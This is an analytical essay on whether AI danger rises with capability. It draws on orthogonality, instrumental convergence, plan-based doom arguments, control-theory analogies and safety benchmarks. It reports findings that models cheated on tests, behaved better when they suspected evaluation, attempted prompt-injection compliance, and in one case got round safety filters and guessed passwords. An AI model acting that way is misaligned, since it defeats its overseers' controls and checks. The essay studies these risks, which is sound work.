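A longer lever lifts a heavier load, but the user still decides which way to push. Intelligence likewise adds power without setting a direction. In a 2012 paper, Nick Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Orthogonal means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where you can't work out a point's position on one axis from its position on the other. A brilliant system might work to cure malaria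 or to make as many bottles as possible, and becoming more intelligent would not in itself change its goal.

The lever comparison fails here because making a system stronger does not correct an error in its aim. Suppose the aim is off by a small angle, and a system with capability *k* has an unwanted effect of *k* times the sine of that angle. With an error of 5 degrees, the unwanted effect is about 0.09 units when *k* is 1 and 0.87 units when *k* is 10, which is nearly as large as the weaker system's total effect. If people can cope with one unit of unwanted effect, they can tolerate an error of almost 6 degrees at *k* = 10, but only about 0.06 of a degree at *k* = 1,000. Nobody knows how to measure such an angle in a real system, and real harm may not grow in proportion to capability. But an aim that was accurate enough for one system may not be accurate enough for a more capable successor.

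Wiener had a gloomier view of obedience. He wrote in 1960 that slaveholders wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". He thought that a clever Greek slave must often have controlled his duller Roman master. If the same is true of machines, greater capability reduces obedience, and the coupling claim follows almost directly. The orthogonality thesis implies that it need not be true. The slave had goals of his own, whereas a machine could be extremely capable and have no goal except to follow instructions. The thesis only concerns what is possible, though, not which goals real systems will end up with.

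The case for alarm rests on a second idea, instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out in 2008 and Bostrom developed. The idea is that very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. A system meant to make bottles and one meant to cure malaria would both benefit from having money and computing power, and from making sure nobody switches them off. In Samuel's terms, these steps are subsidiary intentions, and they can bring a system into conflict with people who don't object to its goal. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but they would still be rivals if both projects needed the same energy.

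Grace replies that this depends on how much effort and resources it would take to seize control. She would like some good romance in her life, and control of the universe would no doubt help, but getting it would be so difficult that she never considers it. For an AI system to reason differently, seizing control would have to become so easy that it went from a laughable option to obviously the best one. The goal also has to be long-term, since a player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game has no time to build up resources for later.

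She also thinks that errors in a system's goals may be small. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators that learn from photographs hardly ever do, and a system that learns human values from examples might do about as well. However, anyone can see when a face has no nose, and there is no equally quick check for values. Her point about the effort of taking control is better, but it gets weaker as systems improve, because greater capability is one of the things that would reduce that effort.

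A machine that chooses its own steps is more like an employee than a lever. The Roots of Progress' *Four lenses on AI risks* applies economists' principal–agent problem, which arises whenever one party acts on behalf of another. An employee may chase a bonus in ways that hurt the company, and some people who are taught a rule learn only not to get caught. Societies deal with this through laws, reputation and limits on power. The essay recommends giving AI no more freedom and no less scrutiny than a person would have. That advice is sensible for systems about as capable as the people who check their work, but less helpful once a system can do things its auditors can't follow.

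### Two places to look for the danger

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes AI systems by their autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do) and intelligence (how well they do them). A program that plays superhuman Go is very intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that needs constant supervision is general but not autonomous. Aguirre thinks systems that are high in all three are the most dangerous, because that combination makes people so effective and would allow machines to replace them. He wants governments to prevent such systems and developers to build "Tool AI" instead. These tools could be extremely capable and transform medicine and science. Their risks would be like those of other powerful technologies if engineers make them as controllable as their capability requires.

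On this account, danger is roughly the product of a system's intelligence, autonomy and generality, so it stays small as long as one of them does. If that is right, the claim that capability and danger come together is false, and developers could keep making a system more intelligent while limiting the danger by holding down its autonomy or generality.

Autonomy is much easier to put back than generality. A customer can connect a general-purpose adviser to other software so that it acts on its own advice, but can't easily make a Go program do chemistry. In March 2025 Aguirre still thought autonomy was lagging behind, though he noted that companies were calling 2025 the "year of the agent". A year later Claude Mythos Preview was carrying out most of AISI's simulated network attack by itself.

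In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI says the danger of very capable AI lies in plans, meaning sequences of actions that push the world towards some state that is very hard to reach. He calls it a common misconception that the danger comes from something murky about agents or self-awareness. Written advice counts as an action, so a dangerous plan is still dangerous if an obedient tool writes it and well-meaning people carry it out.

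The two accounts lead to different judgements about the same systems:

| System | If danger lies in the combination (Aguirre) | If danger lies in the task (Bensinger) |
|---|---|---|
| A program that beats everyone at Go | Safe, because it is narrow | Safe, because its plans are only about the board |
| A general agent, as able as the best people, that runs an ordinary business | Dangerous, because all three properties meet | The task itself adds little danger |
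| An adviser that designs a technology far beyond human ability for people to build | Manageable, because people stay in control | Very dangerous, whoever does the building |

The adviser matters most, because Aguirre's proposal depends on being able to use systems like it for hard problems. GPT-N was an adviser in the fusion generator example, since it only answered a question, but the harm came from what the finished device could do. Bensinger's more general argument would apply even if the device were harmless.

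### The argument from plans

Bensinger's example of a very hard goal is fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a software copy of a human brain faster than the original. His argument can be set out in seven steps.

1. Any plan that succeeds at such a goal will usually have to build up a great deal of knowledge and technical ability on the way.
2. That knowledge and ability are enough to do many other dangerous things.
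3. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats, almost regardless of the goal.
4. Human bodies, and the food, water and air that people need, are resources. People are also potential threats, since they could build a rival AI with a different plan.
5. So the vast majority of the plans that would reach the goal would kill everyone if anyone carried them out.
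6. Current methods of building AI lead to systems whose plans are, in the ways that matter, more like a random choice from all those plans than like the plans of very clever people.
7. So a system that can reach such a goal will probably produce a lethal plan, unless someone first finds a way to narrow the range of plans it draws on.

The move to step 5 depends on how hard the goal is. Suppose one plan in ten seizes resources and removes obstacles. For an easy goal, plans that seize resources might work 60% of the time and the others 50%. Resource-seizing plans would then make up 12% of the successful plans, hardly more than their original 10%. For a very hard goal, they might work once in a thousand tries and the others once in a million, so they would make up 99% of the successful plans.

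These figures are invented, and nobody has real ones for brain emulation or anything else. The hard case also may not look like this. Bensinger weights plans by their length, presumably so that short ones count for more, and extra steps make a plan longer. If the steps for seizing resources take ten more binary digits to write down, the usual weighting cuts the plan's weight about a thousandfold. Lethal plans would then dominate only if modest plans almost always failed. That may be true of some goals but not of others that sound just as ambitious.

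### Trained systems and human institutions

Step 6 has drawn the most criticism, because training doesn't select solutions at random. It adjusts a system's weights a little at a time, which strongly favours some solutions, and the system learns mostly from text that people wrote. When a user asks a language model how to raise money for a school, it suggests a raffle or a letter to parents, because people do. Bensinger concedes that neither a random plan nor a human one describes what such systems produce particularly well. But he warns against treating a good imitation as a kind of person. A program can model clouds well without being a cloud, and a system might predict people well through a process quite unlike human thought.

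That warning is fair, but it doesn't justify step 6, which is about what the plans contain. If a system's plans resemble human plans, it matters much less how the system arrived at them. Bensinger's argument is stronger for goals that nobody has ever reached. No text describes how to reach them, so the system has nothing to imitate, and almost everything about the work will differ from what it encountered in training. Developers would probably have to reward whatever gets results, and a plan that gets results may bear little resemblance to a human one.

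Human institutions have also reached very hard goals without lethal plans. Health workers eradicated smallpox without taking over the countries they worked in. Grace makes a similar point about companies by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" in the standard argument for AI risk, and finds that most of it still works. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things no individual could. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end the human race. Grace accepts that corporations may be less dangerous because they are made of people who can rein them in, or because they aren't clever or single-minded enough. But she says that anyone making the argument about AI then has to include those limits and show that they don't apply to AI.

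Bensinger's essay partly does this. He thinks people trust plans in ordinary life because the plans are weak, or because they come from human brains, which share many assumptions. A health worker planning a vaccination campaign never considers removing the population, and doesn't have to be told not to. The success of human institutions therefore shows that safe plans for hard goals exist and that human planners find them. Bensinger can accept both points and still hold that an AI system would not find the same plans, so the disagreement is again about step 6.

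Grace has another reason for doubting that one system will soon reach such goals by itself. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive at the time, worked on it. She argues that a system somewhat cleverer than a person should achieve somewhat more than a person does, which is still far less than a whole society does. This is a good reason to expect slower change than Bensinger does, but it is a weaker one if companies can run a hundred thousand copies of the system.

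### Dividing the work

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that no single system has to hold the whole plan. Developers could provide very advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a limited job, budget and deadline. On a large engineering project, some systems would propose designs, others would look for faults in them, and people would choose among the results. Aircraft makers already divide their work similarly among thousands of people, few of whom could explain the whole aeroplane.

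Drexler's proposal answers step 3 well. A service that has a fixed budget and a week to model one type of brain cell has little use for extra resources, and a separate system would check its work. The proposal doesn't answer step 2, because the finished parts still add up to knowledge that someone could misuse. Someone also has to divide the task. If a goal is so far beyond human ability that only an AI system can work out the parts, that system has to produce the overall plan after all. The economic pressure Gwern describes also applies, since setting budgets and reviewing work takes time that a competitor might save.

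Bensinger's reply to all such proposals is that narrowing the range of plans is the unsolved problem. Developers would need a system that draws only on plans powerful enough to achieve something very hard, yet constrained enough to be far less dangerous. The constraint must also be real, because a system that only learned to act constrained in training might not stay constrained when it meets something new. Bensinger says nobody knows how to check whether a system developing nanotechnology is thinking only about one particular room, is pursuing the intended goal, or is unable to think about people.

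He was right that nobody could check these things in 2023, but the reply is a weaker claim than step 6. It is only that nobody can prove a system's plans won't be like random choices, whereas step 6 is that they will be. Someone with an untested parachute has good reason not to jump, even though it might work. If nobody could undo a failure, the weaker claim may be enough to justify waiting.

Bensinger argues that uncertainty is no reason to expect a good outcome. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody gets an even chance of winning the lottery just because they will either win or lose. The remark is correct about lotteries, where we know that winning tickets are rare, but it can't settle the point in dispute, which is whether safe plans are equally rare among the ones a trained system would produce.

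### What finished work can show

In 2026, AI systems proved difficult new mathematical results and completed large software projects with little supervision. Some of this work would have taken skilled people days or longer. A reader of Bensinger's essay might expect some sign of trouble by now, but a system that proves a theorem seems to have reached a hard goal without gathering resources or removing anyone.

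One reason the essay gives defenders of the argument to say that this doesn't count yet is that mathematics is a closed world. Bensinger says that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, considers only positions on a board, not states of the physical universe. Similarly, a proof needs computing time, but nobody else owns its steps or stands in the way of them, so seizing resources would add little. This is a good reason to give mathematical results little weight on either side, but a weaker reason to dismiss software projects, because programs run on real computers, handle real money and sometimes give their authors access to other people's systems.

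The other reason is that the goals weren't hard enough. Bensinger's argument concerns technology beyond human reach, and a company with enough programmers could have written most of the software that AI wrote in 2026. His threshold is a system that can match clever people across all the work of a hard science. By that standard, finished software projects are evidence about easy goals, and his argument implies that most plans for achieving easy goals are harmless.

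This defence is consistent, but if only superhuman goals count, humanity may not survive the first proper test of the argument. That leaves it open to Andreessen's complaint that people who fear AI never say what would prove them wrong. A fairer version would make predictions about tasks that systems can already do. If step 3 is right, systems should be more likely to take access or resources they weren't given as their tasks get harder, even when all the tasks are well within human ability. Researchers could test this by giving the same system easier and harder versions of one job and counting how often it exceeds its permissions. If the rate didn't rise with difficulty, that would be evidence against Bensinger. AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during tests in 2026, so such behaviour does happen, but without that comparison researchers can't tell whether the cause was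 the difficulty of the task or the way developers trained the system.

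## Does control improve as capability grows?

An agent that exceeds its permissions is a bad product, whatever the cause. Some people conclude that control is part of capability, because a machine nobody can steer is useless and developers will have to learn to steer AI systems to sell them. If so, control should improve as capability grows, and expected harm need not rise.

### Fusion and turbojets

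In *Of myths and moonshine*, Stuart Russell (2014) recalled that the physicist Leo Szilard went home fearing for the world after splitting uranium atoms with neutrons in March 1939. Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, argued that AI need not cause such fears if researchers treat giving systems the right goals as an intrinsic part of their work, as fusion researchers treat containment.

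A fusion reactor has to hold together fuel that tends to fly apart. Gravity does this in a star, and engineers can use magnetic fields instead. *Nuclear Fusion, "AI," and Big Science* (2025), a post on a personal blog, describes how waves build up in the hot fuel, the field stops confining it, and the fuel escapes to the edge of the container. The fuel then cools and the reaction stops, so nobody can build a working reactor first and add the containment later.

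AI would be like a fusion reactor in this respect only if a system stopped being useful when it got out of control. A chatbot that ignores every question is useless, but a system that follows instructions 9,999 times out of 10,000 is still worth buying. Fusion also works without containment if the aim is an explosion. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, seventy years before any laboratory got more energy from a fusion experiment than its lasers delivered to the target.

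Russell also gave a technical reason why usefulness doesn't guarantee control. If a system optimizes something that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often push the others to extremes. For example, a police state might meet Ashby's targets for jobs, crime and income, since none of them covers freedom. Russell's comparison was a recommendation to his field, and he doesn't seem to think companies have followed it. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports his warning that they are gambling recklessly with humanity's future.

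Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930 but didn't run one until 1937, so the comparison still holds. TechSpot quotes LeCun as saying that turbojets eventually became "incredibly reliable and safe". In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said it would be stupid to put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, and that airliners took decades of careful engineering to become safe.

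That record came from trial and error, as TIME's editors noted. In 1954, for example, two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked, and manufacturers built later airliners differently. For AI to follow the same path, developers would have to be able to reproduce failures in tests, and society would have to survive the failures that the tests missed. Tests may also be less reliable for AI because an AI system, unlike a jet engine, could behave better when it is being watched.

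LeCun's optimism is mostly about systems that don't exist yet. In a talk quoted in *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and said that today's language models depend on fine-tuning instead. He told an audience at Brown University in April 2026 that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026). His comparison is therefore weak evidence that the agents companies already sell are safe.

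### Governors and amplifiers

In 1788 James Watt and Matthew Boulton fitted a steam engine with a centrifugal governor, a device that millers already used, so that the engine could regulate its own speed. Two heavy balls hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and pull a linkage that partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and the valve opens. Machines that spin thread break it if their speed surges, so the governor made the engine more useful as well as easier to control.

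But some governors made engines less steady. The speed swung up and down more and more widely, which engineers called hunting. In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote down the equations of motion for an engine and its governor, and worked out when a small disturbance would die away and when it would grow.

Suppose a correction passes through three stages, such as a valve, a pipe and a flywheel, and each takes about a second to respond. If *K* is the strength of the correction, the growth rate *s* of a disturbance satisfies (*s* + 1)³ + *K* = 0, which expands to *s*³ + 3*s*² + 3*s* + (1 + *K*) = 0. Disturbances die away only if the product of the two middle coefficients is larger than the last term, 1 + *K*. That product is 9, so *K* must be below 8.

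The governor also reduces a lasting error in speed to 1/(1 + *K*) of its original size. With *K* = 4, it removes four-fifths of the error. With *K* = 10, it would remove ten-elevenths if the engine settled, but the engine hunts, meaning its speed keeps rising and falling, because each strong correction arrives after the engine has already started to recover. Delay is also a problem for anyone supervising AI. A manager who takes an hour to respond may be quick enough for a factory, but an AI agent can take thousands of steps in that hour.

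In 1927, Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, used feedback to solve a different problem, the distortion of long-distance telephone calls. The calls passed through many amplifiers in a row, and each one distorted the sound a little. Black's idea was to build an amplifier much stronger than he needed and subtract a small part of its output from its input.

Let *A* be the amplifier's raw gain and *b* the fraction of the output fed back. If the input is *x* and the output is *y*, the amplifier receives *x* − *by*, so *y* = *A*(*x* − *by*). Solving for *y* shows that the gain with feedback, called the closed-loop gain, is *A*/(1 + *Ab*). With *A* = 10,000 and *b* = 0.01, that is about 99. Black's design therefore reduces the gain by about 99%, and the table shows the benefits.

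| Raw gain *A* | Closed-loop gain when *b* = 0.01 | Change if *A* halves | Change if *b* is 10% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −33% | +5% |
| 10,000 | 99 | −1% | +11% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | −0.01% | +11% |

Spare gain makes the amplifier much less sensitive to its own faults. If a worn part halves the gain, *A*, the output hardly changes when *A* is large. But feedback doesn't correct errors in *b*, the fraction of the output fed back, because the circuit uses *b* to measure its output. A small percentage change in *b* changes the output by *Ab*/(1 + *Ab*) times that percentage, and this factor approaches 1 as *A* grows. So engineers can control a powerful amplifier only as accurately as they measure its output.

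### People as the measuring device

Training a chatbot works loosely like Black's amplifier, with human judgement in the role of *b*. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. If the comparison holds, more powerful training should remove the mistakes people notice but keep the ones in their own judgement. For example, if people prefer answers that agree with them, a more capable system should become better at flattery.

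This comparison is only an illustration. A governor works for as long as the engine runs, but training usually ends before customers use the AI system, and nothing automatically corrects the system's errors after that. In Black's circuit, *b* depends on a few simple components that a stronger amplifier doesn't change. In AI training, *b* depends on human judgement, and it can get worse as *A* grows because a more capable system can write wrong answers that are harder to spot. No single number describes human judgement either, since it is reliable on a short sum and poor on a program of 10,000 lines.

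### Which safety scores rise with capability?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured whether more capable language models were also safer. They gave each model 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and found the combination of scores on which the models differed most. They used this combination, which explained about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, as a capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched.

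A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. On every test in the table, a higher score means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse.

| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
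| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Resisting attacks written by an AI attacker | −43% |
| Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −50% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half the safety tests mostly measured general ability. A developer could raise those scores by training a bigger model and then present the increase as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Models that knew more about ethics did not behave better in the games. The flattery result matches the prediction from the feedback comparison, and the weapons result supports the ability reading of the coupling claim.

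In the tests on attacks, more capable models did much better on an older set of misleading questions (a correlation of 81.5%), but were no better at resisting "jailbreaks", requests written to get round a model's refusals. A fixed set of questions gets easier as models improve, but attackers look for whatever still works.

Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which kinds of safety improve with capability. They include Russell's point about neglected variables in a list of "dubious intuitive arguments", alongside several from the other side. That seems unfair to Russell, who was describing a danger in very capable systems that no test in 2024 could measure. Their correlations also need careful interpretation, because with 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 39% in either direction could easily be chance, and models from the same company are not really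 independent.

The pattern for flattery has since changed, at least at one company. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less likely to flatter users than Sonnet 4.6, the weaker model it replaced. So developers could weaken the link between capability and flattery by working on it.

Recent results on prompt injection are also mixed. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping an AI agent will obey them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report published with the model in July, includes two tests of models without extra safeguards. The security company Gray Swan built the first with the British and American governments' AI testers and several developers. Anthropic built the second, which covers agents that use a web browser.

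| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 tries (first test) | Share of attempts that succeed (browser test) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.7% |

Of the four models, Mythos 5 was the best at building exploits and Sonnet 5 was the worst, but attackers in the browser test succeeded about thirty times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. In the first test, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted attacks better than the two smaller versions, but hardly better than GPT-5.5. Capability may help a model detect a trick, but these results suggest that training against a particular kind of attack matters more.

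### Consistent errors and scattered ones

A system that makes fewer mistakes could still be more dangerous if its remaining mistakes all pushed the same way. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking models the same questions many times and splitting their errors into bias, the consistent part, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance, the part that varies from one attempt to the next. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, and the researchers call variance's share of this total "error-incoherence".

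Suppose two systems each answer ten yes-or-no questions many times, and both are right 90% of the time. The first has a 10% chance of getting each question wrong. On each question its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 90%. The second always gets nine questions right and always gets the tenth wrong, so its error-incoherence is zero. Asking several times and taking the most common answer will remove nearly all the first system's mistakes, but it won't fix the second system's. An AI that steadily pursued the wrong goal would be like the second system.

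Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how a model would act in safety-relevant situations. On all of them, errors became more scattered as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers divided attempts at the same question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was much less consistent, though about equally accurate, so the pattern wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected.

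The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but more scattered on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably over many steps.

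If this continues, the researchers suggest, failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. That would count against Bensinger's expectation that plans for very hard goals will mostly involve seizing resources. It would also fit LeCun's comparison, because people have made machines safer by studying accidents. But an accident can be too large to recover from. Taking the most common of several answers works for exam questions, but it can't help after an agent has deleted a company's records.

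Error-incoherence is also variance's share of total error, so it can rise while both bias and variance fall. If a larger model cuts squared bias from 0.10 to 0.01 and variance from 0.10 to 0.04, its total error falls by three-quarters while its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. Error-incoherence is also averaged over many questions, so a rare but consistent attempt to deceive people would hardly affect it.

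The study's main limit is that nearly all its tasks had a correct answer. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. Where it isn't, they worry that it will become the main source of error as capability removes the others. Black's amplifier has the same problem, since extra power does not reduce the error in *b*.

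### Better behaved and riskier

Anthropic's system cards give the most detailed public record of how one company's models have changed. They include assessments of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. In February 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as its predecessor, though more often in some areas. Mythos Preview followed two months later. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of its card, Anthropic called it the company's best-aligned model "by a significant margin" but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released.

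Anthropic explained this by comparing it to mountaineering. A more skilled guide makes fewer mistakes, but clients hire that guide for more dangerous climbs. On the expected-harm reading, harmful actions have become less likely, but each one could do more damage because people give a more capable system harder work and wider access.

Alignment has not improved steadily with capability. Anthropic rated Mythos 5, released in June, slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview and about level with Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5, a less capable model released the same month, was less aligned than the recent Opus and Mythos models. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* describes a test that gives models a chance to cheat. Opus 4.7 cheated 45% of the time, no less often than the earlier model. But it was much better at following an instruction not to cheat, which lowered its rate to 12.5%, compared with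 37.5% for the earlier model.

In July Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the best alignment scores so far on its automated audit and cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested. But the company rated the risk of serious harm from its models' misaligned actions as "very low", though higher than before Mythos Preview. Staff monitoring Opus 5's use inside the company found that it sometimes tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions to finish a task. An early version that had accidentally been logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

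Such attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. That is a low rate for a chatbot, but an agent may produce 200 responses in one job. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the attempts were independent, about 2% of such jobs would include at least one. Anthropic found no sign that Opus 5 was pursuing a goal of its own in these cases. It was trying to do what the user had asked, as in the bottle factory case.

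When Anthropic's filters flag certain requests, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead of Opus 5. The combined system is slightly less aligned by some measures, because Opus 4.8 scores worse on them. Anthropic still believes the combination is safer, since the older model is less capable.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk is rising. He adds that the lack of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against this. His argument fits Anthropic's ratings, but those ratings are judgements. Nobody has measured how much damage a misaligned action by each model could do, so nobody can calculate whether the potential damage is growing faster than the probability of such an action is falling.

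The audit scores may also overstate how well models behave, and this is where LeCun's comparison with turbojets is weakest. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, models misbehave less when they think someone is testing them, and misbehaviour rose modestly when researchers suppressed that awareness inside Opus 4.6. Opus 5 mentioned suspecting a test less often than other recent models did, but Anthropic doesn't know why. Its researchers also examined the model's internal activity and found cases where Opus 5 was aware of being graded and didn't mention it.

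A record of released models also leaves out models that companies build but don't release. If a company cancelled a release because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions, that would support one part of the idea that a product needs control, since the company would have refused to sell something it couldn't rely on. But the company would already have built the model, so its ability to make a system more capable would have outpaced its ability to control it.

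### Using AI to study control

More capable AI systems could improve control most directly by doing the research on control themselves, an approach called automated alignment research. Anthropic already uses AI for much of its checking. For Opus 5, people read hundreds of transcripts closely, while automated tools summarized more than a million transcripts from the model's training.

Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to compare a near-final draft of the Opus 5 alignment assessment with internal discussions and look for anything misleading. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest but found two main shortfalls. The draft didn't cover how Opus 5 behaves when directing other AI agents, whose claims Opus 5 sometimes passed on to users without checking. It also understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later withdrew them. Anthropic revised the draft and plans to study both problems further.

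Those corrections were useful, and people could confirm them by checking the records. It is much harder to know what the reviewer missed, especially as it came from the same family of models and may share some of the same faults. If people train the next system on its judgements, they replace one source of error in *b* with another.

AI may therefore speed up work on capability more than work on control, because capability is easier to score. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 made a piece of software run 449 times faster, which anyone can check by timing it. No equally simple test shows that a model will behave well when it is not being monitored. Anthropic also reports that AI has sped up its engineering more than its research judgement, and researchers need that judgement to decide whether a safety test measures the right thing.

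## Can people keep a powerful machine in check from outside it?

Even without a test of how an AI system behaves unwatched, people may be able to limit what it can reach, how much it can spend and who acts on its advice. The strongest case that capability need not bring danger relies on such limits. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, make that case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and they think this will take neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

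Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they expect it to change most people's work. They compare it to electricity and the internet. They claim that AI will change the world over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people will have many chances to steer it.

### Four stages between a model and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should measure power rather than intelligence. A brilliant chemist in a locked room, for example, has little power. People have gained most of their power from tools and knowledge, not from better brains, and AI is another such tool. So they can accept that AI's capability will grow a great deal and still deny that its power over people must grow as fast.

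In their account, a new capability affects society only after passing through four stages, each with its own causes of delay. The table is based on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, which use software as the example.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | A better language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
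| Products | A code editor that uses the model | Trials of how much it helps people | Making it reliable enough for real work |
| Early adoption | Individuals build simple programs | Surveys | Learning to use it, and worries about safety |
| Adaptation | Software made for each person or team | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms and changing laws |

Self-driving cars are an example of these delays. A game-playing program can improve by playing millions of games against itself in a few hours, but a car has to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Developers therefore had to expand testing a little at a time, over more than two decades.

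A faster model also can't speed up work that it doesn't do. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job before AI. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding ten times as fast, the whole job would go about 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI did the coding instantly, the job would go only 1.5 times as fast.

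The core thesis of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the system, so that it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a system that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years, before it could cure anyone. This is why they don't expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to lead to superintelligence. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

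The argument works better for benefits than for harms, because attackers don't have to wait for institutions. In the coding example, a criminal can skip testing, maintenance and accountability and keep nearly all the gain in speed. A sympathetic review from the technology publisher O'Reilly raised a related worry about scale. People used to reject qualified women and minority job applicants one at a time, but an AI system can make such decisions in volumes that no person could.

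### The crane operator

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without first aligning it, and they write in the guide that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The methods are familiar ones, in which auditors test a system before release and at intervals afterwards, monitors watch it while it runs and call in a person when something looks wrong, and engineers give each program only the access it needs for its job. They say a reader can accept this argument without accepting their argument about slow adoption, and vice versa.

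They are much less hopeful about building safety into the model itself. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Their example is phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords. A model that refused to write persuasive emails would be useless to honest customers, so the better defences are mail filters, warnings in web browsers and training for staff.

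Narayanan thinks controlling AI could become most of what people do at work. Before the industrial revolution, many jobs consisted of lifting, carrying and cutting. Machines took over that labour, and people moved to operating and supervising them. In his Seoul talk, he compared future office workers to crane and forklift operators, with AI doing the heavy mental work while a person stays in control.

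Ashby's crane driver could control a load far beyond his own strength because the job called for judgement, which the crane lacked. But when machines took over muscle, people still had thinking. If machines take over thinking too, people may have no advantage left to supervise with. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. Executives who approve whatever the system advises are not supervising it in practice.

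A supervisor doesn't always have to be cleverer than what it supervises. Banks limit how much their traders can risk and require a second signature on large payments, and those rules work even on traders who are much better at finance than the people enforcing them. But the rules work because the traders can't easily get round them. Most limits on an AI agent are software, and by 2026 the best models were very good at finding flaws in software.

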